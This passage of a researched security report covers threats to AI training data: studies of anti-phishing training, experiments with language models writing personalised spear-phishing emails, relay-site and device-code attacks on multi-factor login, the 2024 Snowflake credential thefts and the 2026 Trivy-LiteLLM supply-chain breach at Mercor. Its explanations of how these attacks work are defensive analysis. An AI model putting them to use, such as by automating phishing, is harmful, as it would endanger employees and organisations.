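One reason for the weak effect is that most people did not read the advice. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw a training page completed it. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. The hospital also required a separate annual security course, but employees who had taken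 it in the past month did no better than those who were overdue.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which employees who were offered training did worse than those who were not. A large company sent 14,733 employees eight imitation phishing emails each over 15 months. Half the employees were shown a training page if they fell for one. That half went on to enter a password or take some other dangerous step 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Reading the page was voluntary, so the result does not rule out that better training would help.

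The same experiment found that warnings reduced dangerous actions. A third of the employees saw a short banner above each imitation email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a longer one with reasons, and a third saw none. Dangerous actions fell from 2,994 without a banner to 998 with the short one and 893 with the long one, and the difference between the two banners was not significant. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, because a banner would appear only if the company's software recognised the email as suspicious, whereas in the experiment every imitation email sent to the two banner groups had one.

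Lain and colleagues also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious messages. They found that people kept using it throughout the 15 months, and that a large company could detect a new campaign within minutes of its start because somebody almost always reported it. If the company acts quickly, the few people who recognise a phishing email can protect colleagues who would have fallen for it.

Later studies mostly agree that training achieves little. A large reproduction, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), found training ineffective. In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), the Zurich researchers found that training led to small improvements, but employees improved just as much when they received only a warning about the consequences of failing again. This suggests people may benefit more from a reminder that phishing exists than from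 the lesson.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback. It acknowledges that it could not fully exclude other explanations. One email can attract 17 times as many clicks as another, so a few easier-to-spot emails towards the end would produce the same trend. The hospital trial avoided this problem by comparing trained and untrained people who had received the same email.

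None of these experiments took place at an AI company, and engineers may be harder to fool than nurses or shop staff. The Zurich study offers only limited support for this. Employees who used computers for varied office work did no better than those who seldom used them, and people who spent their days in one specialised program were the most vulnerable. Contractors who rate answers in a data vendor's platform may be more like this last group than like an AI company's engineers.

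### Emails written by AI

Spear phishing targets one person with a message tailored to them. It works better than mass phishing but takes time, and language models can do much of the work. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a target, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The tool relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

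The team recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and divided them into four groups. An adapted spam email got 12% of its recipients to click. An email written by human experts and the fully automated emails each got 54%, and automated emails that a person could correct first got 56%. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets. Each automated email cost about four cents, whereas the researchers needed about 34 minutes to do the same research and writing by hand. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version reporting the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

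Each group had about 25 people, so one click changes a group's click rate by four percentage points. Participants had also signed up for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to open one. The comparison with human experts was also slightly uneven, because the experts wrote one email for all 25 people in their group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person.

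A much larger test has since produced lower click rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. The researchers ran free models on their own machines and started with only each person's email address. The personalised AI emails had a 10.0% click rate, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether written by a model or a person. A researcher with phishing experience also wrote individual emails to 100 people, allowing seven minutes for each, and 24.2% clicked.

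Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. Some of that difference probably comes from who received the emails. The team could personalise messages only for people with information online, whereas most recipients of the generic emails had none. The team also sent generic emails to several groups of about 100 people who had information online, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%. Personalisation still raised the click rate compared with those groups, but by less than a factor of three.

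The university's staff had received a warning about phishing exercises a week before the emails began, which presumably lowered every click rate. People with the longest online profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of people with shorter profiles, so having more information about a target did not make the emails more effective.

On these figures, a person writing emails by hand would get about two clicks an hour, and the automated system would get about three clicks per dollar. Automation matters more to criminals who email thousands of people than in campaigns like the two Proofpoint described, which each had fewer than ten targets. Writing ten emails at seven minutes each takes just over an hour, and a group that has chosen its targets so carefully can spare the time. Automation could make more difference against a data vendor with thousands of contractors,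 because nobody would write to each of them by hand.

Models can also recognise phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low enough for a company to tolerate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, which would be too high, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

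### One employee out of 500

Even a large reduction in the click rate may not keep an intruder out, because one employee is enough. Suppose a laboratory has 500 employees, an intruder writes to all of them, and each has a 2% chance of giving up a credential. Each then has a 98% chance of resisting. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 500 resist is 0.98 multiplied by itself 500 times:

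chance of at least one victim = 1 − 0.98^500 ≈ 99.996%

If better training halves each person's risk, the result hardly changes:

chance of at least one victim = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The average number of victims falls from ten to five, which reduces the cleanup work. Cutting each person's risk by two thirds, as the banners did in the Zurich experiment, would still leave about a 96.5% chance that at least one employee falls victim. To lower that chance to 50%, the laboratory would have to reduce each employee's risk to about one in 720.

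The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes independence. Colleagues often receive the same email, so a filter that stops one copy will probably stop them all, and the first person to report it can protect everyone who has not yet opened it. Suppose the filter stops nine campaigns out of ten, and in the tenth each employee has a 20% chance of falling for the email. Each employee's average risk per campaign is still 2%, but the chance that a given campaign will fool anyone is only about 10%. Good filters and quick reporting can therefore help much more than the first calculation suggests. However, an intruder who runs ten such campaigns would have about a 65% chance of fooling at least one employee.

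If some employees are more likely than others to fall for a phishing attempt, but the average chance stays at 2%, the chance that at least one employee falls for it rises slightly.

Small campaigns can succeed too. If ten people each had a 24% chance of clicking, as in the German test of handwritten emails, the chance of at least one click would be about 94%. Not everyone who clicks types in a password, but in the Zurich study nearly three quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action.

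BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that employs several of the German study's researchers, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and to apply containment measures, such as least privilege, more strictly. Organisations can also change the login so that a deceived employee has nothing to disclose that an attacker could use.

### Why one-time codes fail against a relay site

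Many multi-factor logins also require a six-digit code sent to the employee's phone, which a thief who buys an old password does not have. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, measured how much such codes help, using a year of attacks on Google accounts. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts, according to Thubron's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*.

Codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing, and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the owner's phone did better, stopping 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Personal questions, such as where the owner last logged in, stopped as little as 10% of phishing, since a phisher can ask them on a fake page too. No user who used only security keys, small devices that prove the owner's identity, fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

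Thomas and Moscicki do not give the number of those users, and people who buy security keys are probably more careful than most. The figures for codes and prompts also probably overstate how well they work in 2026. Some of the targeted attackers in the Google study already used fake pages that checked the password immediately and then asked for the code. Tools for doing this are now sold as a service. UCSF's *PROOFPOINT IMPERSONATION* (2025), a warning to the university's staff, describes one that steals Microsoft 365 passwords and session cookies, and so gets past multi-factor login.

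These services use relay sites, which are fake login pages that pass information between the employee and the genuine site. When the employee types in a password, the relay passes it to the genuine site within seconds. The genuine site accepts the password and sends a code to the employee's phone. The employee is expecting a code, so they type it into the fake page, which passes that on too. The genuine site then issues a session token to the relay, and the attacker keeps the token and is logged in as the employee.

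The code worked as designed. It confirmed that the person with the password also had the phone, but nothing in it shows which website the person typed it into. A short expiry time does not help, because the relay uses the code at once. A prompt on the phone has a similar weakness, since the employee is trying to log in and will approve the request.

A phishing-resistant login closes this gap by including the website's address in the proof of identity. When an employee registers a security key with a site, the key creates two linked numbers and ties them to the site's address. It keeps one number secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a new random number. The browser adds the address of the open page, the key signs both with its secret number, and the site checks the signature with the number it received at registration.

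On a relay site, the browser reports the relay's address, even if it differs from the genuine one by only one letter. The device has no secret number for that address, so it does not produce a signature. If it did, the genuine site would reject the signature because it would contain the wrong address. A fake login window with a convincing address drawn at the top also fails, because the browser uses the page's real address, not the one drawn on it.

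### What phishing-resistant login leaves open

Security keys protect an account only if it accepts no weaker login method. Many systems let people use a code sent by text message when they do not have their key, so a relay site can claim that the key has failed and ask for a code instead. Google's result therefore applies only to people who used security keys exclusively.

Employees also lose keys and replace phones, so the company needs a way to let them back in. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when they were asked for it. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds like an employee and knows a few personal details, an intruder can get in by phoning and posing as one. A stricter procedure might require a video call or a manager's approval, but this also delays honest employees. When an employee gets a call from someone claiming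 to be from IT, Heaton recommends that the employee hang up and call the help desk on a number they already have.

Some attacks send the employee to the genuine site. TechRadar reports that the false event invitations used device-code phishing as well as relay sites. A device code is a short code that connects a device without a keyboard, such as a television, to an account. The attacker starts the process on their own machine and persuades the victim to enter the code on the real login page. If the victim uses a security key there, it will work because the address is correct, and the attacker's machine will then be connected to the account. Companies that don't need device codes can turn them off.

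The emails sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024 carried malware in an attachment and did not ask for passwords, so a stronger login would not have helped against them. If an employee had opened the attachment on a work computer and no other defence had stopped it, the malware would have given the attackers control of a machine where the employee was probably already logged in.

Infostealers can also copy a session token even after the most secure login. Shorter sessions limit how long the thief can use the token, but users have to log in more often. The saved passwords that infostealers take often keep working much longer, as happened to some customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024.

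## Snowflake customers, 2024: old stolen passwords and company data stores

Snowflake is an American company that runs data warehouses for other businesses. In 2024 a small group of hackers logged in to its customers' warehouses with passwords that infostealers had collected, some more than three years earlier, and copied billions of records. No victim appears to have reported AI training sets among the stolen data, but the case is closely comparable to training-data theft because companies draw training data from the same kind of store and the hackers needed only passwords to copy the records.

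### What a data warehouse holds

A company's records usually start out in separate systems for orders, payments and complaints. A data warehouse copies them into large tables, so that an analyst can find out, for example, how many of the customers who complained in March had left by June. Mandiant (2024), Google's incident-response company, describes Snowflake as a platform for storing and analysing both structured data, such as rows of payments, and unstructured data, such as documents.

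This also suits a team preparing training data. If the insurer in the first section keeps its claims letters and staff replies in a warehouse, one query can match them, and the team may well save the result there as another table. A thief who copies every table they can access could take the training set without knowing what it was, or take records that were going to be made into one.

The U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* lists what the hackers took, including call and text records, bank details, payroll records, and passport and social security numbers. The list does not mention training data. This is only weak evidence that they took none, because the law often requires companies to disclose the loss of personal data but may not require them to disclose the loss of a table of training examples without names.

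### From an infected laptop to a ransom demand

The earliest password thefts that Mandiant traced date from November 2020, according to Duo's *Mandiant: 165 Snowflake Customers 'Potentially Exposed' in Campaign*. Well-known infostealers had taken the passwords from computers outside Snowflake. Some of these were the laptops of contractors whom customers had hired to help them use Snowflake. The contractors also used the laptops for games or pirated software. A contractor may work for several companies, often with administrator rights, so one infected laptop could give an attacker access to several companies' data warehouses.

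An infostealer takes everything it finds on a machine, whereas a phisher usually wants the login for one system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) reports that some browsers copy saved passwords between a person's computers, so a work password can end up on a home computer that the employer has never seen. Criminals sell the stolen data as "logs", one bundle per infected machine, and share many of them openly, so a password can circulate for years.

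Buyers search the logs for the type of account they want. One group that Mandiant describes used them to find cloud accounts and mine cryptocurrency there at the owners' expense. The Snowflake hackers presumably searched for Snowflake logins. At least 79.7% of the accounts they used had a history of exposed credentials, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant: 'Exposed credentials' led to Snowflake attacks* (2024). Many customers could therefore have found their passwords in the logs and changed them in time, but only by monitoring criminal markets and including their contractors' logins in the search.

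Mandiant found that the accounts did not require a second factor, many owners had not changed their passwords (in some cases for four years), and the customers had not restricted logins to trusted networks. Fixing any one of these gaps could have stopped a large share of the logins. An attacker who had only bought an old password would also have had to phish the second factor, and yearly password changes would have invalidated the oldest passwords.

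Mandiant dates the first activity to 14 April 2024, while the Justice Department puts the start in February. Once inside an account, the hackers listed its users and roles, checked which tables the account could open, and chose what to export. Mandiant noticed a distinctive jump in the number of different tables the affected accounts opened. Snowflake keeps the relevant logs for a year by default, so investigators could reconstruct much of this afterwards. That may have been impossible with Microsoft's storage link. But someone has to be monitoring the logs to use them to stop a theft in progress. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Mandiant's investigation began with stolen records it had obtained in April and later traced to one customer's warehouse. Snowflake says it became aware of the activity on 23 May.

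The hackers then threatened to publish the data unless the owners paid, and advertised some of it on criminal forums.

### The losses and the convictions

By June 2024 Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they were "potentially exposed", though some of them might have lost nothing. In August 2026 the Justice Department said the hackers had compromised the data of at least 165 customers.

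The best-documented loss is AT&T's. The hackers took call and text records for more than 100 million of the telephone company's customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). The records showed who had contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that FBI leaders had warned the theft could expose communications between agents and secret sources.

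AT&T paid a ransom of $370,000 in Bitcoin. After police arrested one of the hackers, another posted what he claimed were the AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A victim who pays to have stolen data deleted, including a training set, cannot check that every copy is gone.

Ticketmaster, which sells event tickets, may have lost data about even more people. Antipov (2026), in *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports about 560 million users. That number probably comes from the thieves' advertisement, so it is less reliable than the one for AT&T. Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, did disclose that the attacks had affected it. The Justice Department's total of at least 100 million people doesn't help to check the Ticketmaster figure, because AT&T's customers alone would account for it.

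The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost more than $9.5 million. Those losses average roughly $58,000 for each of the 165 organisations, which is not much for companies of this size. The total excludes any losses to their customers. A company that considered only its own likely loss might have decided that stronger logins were not worth the trouble.

Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. Moucka had made at least $495,000 and faced between two and 32 years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for 27 October. Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier who was stationed in South Korea at the time, was sentenced to 70 months on 25 September. Prosecutors said Wagenius made about $1,500 selling stolen data. A third suspect, John Binns, has left a Turkish prison and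 obtained Turkish citizenship, which rules out extradition, according to KrebsOnSecurity's sources (2026).

### Why one password was enough

The path to a Snowflake customer's data was much shorter than the one from the engineer's laptop token in the first section:

saved password → warehouse account → tables

The hackers did not need to move laterally, because the company had already gathered its data in the warehouse. The login page was on the internet, so they never had to enter the company's office network, and that network's defenses made no difference. Mandiant describes two kinds of login that intruders use from infostealer logs. A login for a company's private network gives them a foothold from which to move further in, while a login for a system that holds sensitive data can lead straight to theft and extortion.

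Least privilege would still have helped, since an account with access only to one department's sales figures would have been of little use to the hackers compared with a contractor's administrator account.

Each Snowflake customer's account has its own users and passwords, so the hackers could log in through the normal login page with a correct password, without breaching Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's environment, and traced every incident it handled in this campaign to customers' credentials.

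Mandiant investigated jointly with Snowflake, so its findings call for some caution. Snowflake also acknowledged that an intruder had got into a former employee's demonstration accounts, but said they held no sensitive data. The guilty plea makes the company's version of events more convincing, since prosecutors also describe stolen customer logins and no break-in at Snowflake itself.

### Who should have required a second factor

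Cloud providers usually protect the service itself, while customers decide who may log in and how. By this division of responsibility, the thefts were the customers' failure. Snowflake said that the thefts did not result from any vulnerability or misconfiguration in its products. It already offered built-in multi-factor login and strongly recommended that customers require it at least for their most powerful administrators. The customers had also left old passwords in place and had not restricted logins to trusted networks.

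Snowflake can be criticised for how it offered multi-factor login. Duo points out that Snowflake did not enrol users automatically, so each had to sign up individually. A customer with 300 users therefore depended on all 300 to do so, including contractors who might log in only a few times a year. Snowflake also knew that its customers stored their most sensitive records in bulk on its service, so it could have treated a password alone as too weak for any of them.

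Snowflake seems to be right about how the hackers got in, but it also seems to have been better placed than its customers to stop them. It could change a default to close a gap that more than a hundred companies otherwise had to notice separately. Snowflake more or less accepted this in June 2024, when it said it was developing a plan to require stronger protections.

The plan took more than two years to carry out. Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for password logins in new accounts from October 2024, and announced that it would block logins with only a password by November 2025. It then decided to make the change in stages. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules it for September 2025 to January 2026 for people who use the main web interface, May to July 2026 for new users, and August to October 2026 for everyone else.

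The last stage also bans passwords for machine identities. This is probably the hardest part, because somebody has to find and change every program that logs in with a password. Snowflake moved the final date from August to October 2026 because customers had found the original schedule too complex, according to the Portuguese edition of its timetable, *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*.

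KrebsOnSecurity reported in September 2026 that Snowflake now requires a second factor on all accounts, though there may be exceptions. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that finds users who don't yet comply and lets customers extend their deadlines.

### The trade in stolen logins since then

Stolen credentials were the second most common way attackers got in, at 16% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, behind software flaws at 33% (Kutscher, 2025, *M-Trends 2025*). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that software flaws still led in 2025, at 32%.

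The true share of stolen credentials may be higher. SANS, a security training organisation, discusses this possible under-reporting in its summary of the 2026 figures. It also describes access brokers, who break into a company and hand the access to another criminal, often a ransomware group. The share of cases that began with such a break-in doubled from 15% to 30%, though this figure seems to cover ransomware only. If a broker got in with a stolen password months earlier, an investigator may no longer be able to tell.

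This trade now includes logins for AI services. Okta examined logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which a seller released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. One log came from someone in Israel who had downloaded an infected copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and it included session data for ChatGPT. Okta also found software that lets buyers pick out session tokens for AI services from a large collection of logs.

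Okta concludes that most of the machines held session tokens related to AI. This depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines. Those tokens open all of a person's Google services, so many of the victims may never have used Google's AI models. The figures for Anthropic are easier to interpret. Okta found 561 Anthropic tokens on 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the tokens had not expired when the seller released the logs. Even unexpired tokens may not have worked, because Anthropic may have cancelled them. The batch also contained 24 API keys for AI services, and these keys were still valid.

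A stolen session token for a chatbot may give access to the owner's saved conversations, and a developer's API key may give access to files a company has uploaded for fine-tuning. Many buyers, though, probably just want to use expensive models at somebody else's expense. A second authentication factor would have stopped most of the Snowflake logins, but it does not stop a thief with a live session token.

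One newer defence ties the session token to the device that received it, so a copy won't work on another computer. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support as well. Okta expects it to eventually make a measurable difference. This defence won't protect an API key saved in a text file.

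## From a security scanner to a training-data company: Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, 2026

The Snowflake hackers depended on infostealers that had infected laptops more or less at random. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP put a credential stealer into legitimate software that companies often run on servers, which hold more powerful credentials than a laptop does. The victims included Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. Intruders copied files from Mercor's systems, but nobody has shown publicly that training data was among them.

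The attack went through two pieces of free software before it reached Mercor:

Trivy's tokens → altered Trivy → LiteLLM's publishing token → altered LiteLLM → Mercor's credentials → (unknown) → Mercor's data

### Trivy and the unfinished rotation

Trivy is a security scanner made by Aqua Security. Developers usually run it in a build pipeline, where it checks their software for known flaws whenever they change it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub and extracted a powerful access token.

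The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua later found that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive", so the attackers still had working credentials. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, a vulnerability record, suggests how this might have happened. The team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once. For example, a team might replace keys A and B on Monday and key C on Wednesday. If key C gives access to the place where the team stores A and B, a thief with the old C can copy the new A and B on Tuesday. When the team cancels the old C on Wednesday, it believes that it has locked the thief out, but the thief still has the new A and B.

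Mondoo says only that the attackers could have done this. The UAE Cyber Security Council also blames the later attack on incomplete rotation. A team can avoid the problem by cancelling every old credential before issuing new ones, but everything that depends on those credentials stops working until they are replaced. CISA accepted a similar disruption in May when it took its whole development environment offline.

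On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered existing versions of the tool that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. On GitHub, a version number is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough permission can move it. The attackers moved 76 of the tool's 77 labels to code that included a credential stealer. A pipeline that had used the same version for years now ran the stealer before the genuine scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

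Those developers had trusted a version label to keep pointing to the same code. They could instead have referred to the code by its hash, a long string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. Aqua recommends this and warns against relying on the "Immutable" badge that GitHub displays next to some releases. But Aqua's account of that feature is confusing. In one place it credits the feature with protecting the one version the attackers left alone, and in another it suggests they skipped that version because changing it might have drawn attention.

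The Trivy team thought it had contained the attack about three hours after it began. On 22 March the attackers returned, published more altered copies and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers who downloaded certain Trivy versions from its site between 19 and 23 March that the attackers may have their credentials.

Aqua says the attack did not affect its commercial product, which is based on Trivy. The commercial version takes changes from the free one only after a delay and a security review, so it never included the malicious release.

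### LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the theft of LiteLLM's credentials to three weaknesses in that pipeline. The pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM, including one for PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get most of their packages.

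A scanner doesn't need to publish the code it reads, and LiteLLM's developers probably didn't intend to give Trivy the power to publish theirs. But like the intruder's code in the laptop example, the scanner ran where powerful credentials were available.

Correcting any of the three weaknesses might have stopped the attack. If the pipeline had pinned Trivy to a specific version by its hash, it would have kept using clean code. If the scan had run in a separate environment, the stealer would have found only the few credentials a scan needs. LiteLLM has since started separating its tests, scans and publishing for this reason.

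The third correction is to replace long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. PyPI can issue a temporary credential to a named pipeline when it publishes a package, so there would be no token to steal during an earlier scan, and one stolen during publishing would soon expire. LiteLLM is also moving to this system. It would not stop an attacker who can make the pipeline itself publish something, as happened at Trivy, where the attackers used a compromised machine identity to trigger the project's own release process.

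The attackers seem to have bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) first suggested that the attackers had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and Dholakia and Jaff later described stolen pipeline tokens. Both could describe the same theft, since a publishing token normally belongs to an account. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the project's main repository, so a developer reading the public code on GitHub that day would have seen nothing wrong.

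The attackers needed this token to work for only a few days, though many leaked keys stay valid for years. They altered Trivy on 19 March and published the malicious LiteLLM packages on 24 March. Aqua published guidance for users on 20 March and told them to rotate every secret that an affected pipeline could reach. If LiteLLM's team had done this in time, the stolen token would have been useless. Neither LiteLLM document says when the altered scanner ran, so it is hard to judge how much time the team had.

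### Forty minutes on PyPI

The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon after. According to LiteLLM, they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check which version they have. PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, so the longer period is probably a precaution.

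The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and other secrets in its settings. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

Forty minutes is a long time for such a popular library. The trade site TechInformed puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month. If downloads were spread evenly:

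95 million ÷ 43,200 minutes in a month × 40 minutes ≈ 88,000 downloads

The download count is not an estimate of the number of victims, because many of those downloads would have been for a particular older version, and one busy pipeline can download the same package hundreds of times a day. Some victims, though, had never chosen to use LiteLLM. Other packages, such as tools for building AI agents, install it automatically, so a developer may not know it is there.

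People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, did not receive the malware. They were protected because LiteLLM's developers build the image from a list that gives an exact version for each component. The build also does not use the packages from PyPI. Docker itself offered little protection, since a team that built its own image that morning and set it to install the newest LiteLLM could still have received the malware.

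Fixing versions also stops a team from receiving security updates automatically. One compromise is to accept new versions only after a waiting period, which LiteLLM now plans to do. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, but avoiding the altered copies of Trivy on Docker's site would have required a wait of more than three days. Waiting works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime, and a team may have to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

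Companies that installed the malware could still have made it harder for it to send out stolen credentials by letting their servers connect only to addresses on an approved list. The fine-tuning job on a private network in AWS's guidance has this kind of protection. However, if the malware in Trivy could not reach the attackers' server and had found a suitable token, it uploaded the credentials to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Most software companies would have GitHub on their approved list.

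### How many organisations the attack reached

The security company CloudSEK matched about 434,000 captured files to more than 2,100 organisations by one count and more than 2,500 by another. That is roughly 170 to 200 files per organisation, presumably because many of the files came from pipelines that ran repeatedly.

A match suggests that the malware ran somewhere connected to an organisation, but it does not confirm a breach, because the secrets the malware sent might have been expired, trivial, or cancelled before anyone tried them. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in an international register of AI incidents, does not make this distinction. It gives the figure as 434,000 "software pipelines" and counts all the organisations as affected.

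Very few organisations have confirmed a breach. Mercor was the first to do so, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that CERT-EU, which handles computer security for EU institutions, attributed a breach at the European Commission to the earlier Trivy attack. SANS also mentions an investigation at the data company Databricks and a release of data connected with the drug company AstraZeneca, but neither is a confirmation by the company.

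### What Mercor has confirmed

At the end of March, Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and extorting its owners, claimed to have Mercor's files. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, but did not answer specific questions about the group's claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

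Lapsus$ is older than TeamPCP and has its own methods. Researchers at Wiz thought the two had recently begun to work together, and TeamPCP had reportedly announced that it wanted partners to help extort the companies it had robbed. Lapsus$ may therefore have received Mercor's credentials from TeamPCP, or received the data after somebody else copied it.

Mercor reported its own findings on 25 June in a public update (Mercor, 2026) and in a letter to affected contractors, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it filed with the state of Massachusetts. Most public information about the group's claims comes from lawsuits and from press reports such as Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data*. The law firm Hausfeld summarises one of the lawsuits on its page *Mercor Data Breach*.

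| Question | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by Lapsus$ | Reported or alleged by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did intruders have access? | 24 to 30 March | Unknown | About 24 March in one lawsuit, 27 March in another |
| How did they reach the data? | Malware in LiteLLM gave them access to some systems | Unknown | A stolen login for Mercor's private network |
| How much did they copy? | Some data, with no total | About 4 terabytes | No independent figure |
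| Whose personal information? | A "very limited subset" of nearly 5 million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents | More than 40,000 people |
| Source code and keys? | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes of source code, plus API keys and other secrets | No independent figure |
| Customers' information? | "Very limited" impact | Data about employers | Possibly datasets and details of secret projects |

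The individual amounts that Lapsus$ claimed add up to about 4.15 terabytes, so its figures are consistent with each other, but that doesn't confirm them. The news site The Record reported a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes". The Next Web writes that Mercor found about four terabytes exposed, but Mercor gives no such figure in either of its June documents.

Mercor's statement about contractors sounds very different from the figure of 40,000 people in the lawsuit, but the two are compatible:

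40,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.8%

Many people lost control of their identity documents, even if a company could fairly call 0.8% a very limited subset. Mercor says it has no evidence that anybody has used the data fraudulently.

Mercor is less specific about what happened to customers' information, which is what matters most for training data. It says that many of its customers use their own platforms, so the contractors' work did not pass through Mercor's systems. Mercor may therefore never have held a copy of those customers' finished datasets. It does not say what it stored for its other customers. It privately gave each customer the findings that concerned it.

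### The gap between the credentials and the data

Mercor's letter gives the dates of the intrusion but does not explain how the intruders got from one machine with LiteLLM installed to what may have been several terabytes of files. Any of the shortcuts in the earlier cases could explain this. The machine could have held a cloud key that gave direct access to the storage, a password for a database, or a login that only gave the intruders a place to start looking.

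SANS relays a report that the intruders used a stolen credential for Mercor's VPN, the private connection employees use to reach internal systems. Hackread mentions that Lapsus$ also listed data linked to a VPN service. If the report is right, the intruders had to move laterally, unlike the Snowflake hackers. But nobody has confirmed it, and a group that has copied a company's files could have found VPN data among them without using it to get in.

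The letter also mistakenly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which is what Trivy is. Whoever wrote it probably confused the two. Alternatively, Mercor may have used Trivy as well and lost some credentials that way, but its public update mentions only LiteLLM.

The malicious packages were gone from PyPI within hours, but the intruders had access to Mercor until 30 March. Mercor says that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", which is hard to reconcile with six days of access unless the intruders did little at first. LiteLLM had told affected users to rotate every credential on their machines immediately. Either Mercor had not finished doing this, or the intruders had found another way to keep their access, as they had at Aqua.

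Rotating that quickly would have been difficult, since Mercor first had to find every machine that had installed the package. Mercor now says it regularly rotates all credentials across its cloud platforms, has tightened its network controls, and has arranged 24-hour monitoring. These measures were not necessarily missing in March, since companies also announce improvements to protections they already had.

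Mandiant investigated for both LiteLLM and Mercor, so it may know the attack's whole path from Trivy to Mercor. If one of the lawsuits reaches discovery, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain Mercor's internal records, and some of the details could become public.

### Customers and contractors

Meta paused all its work with Mercor soon after the breach, and two sources told WIRED that the pause was indefinite (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026, a reprint of WIRED's report). OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The result does not appear to be public.

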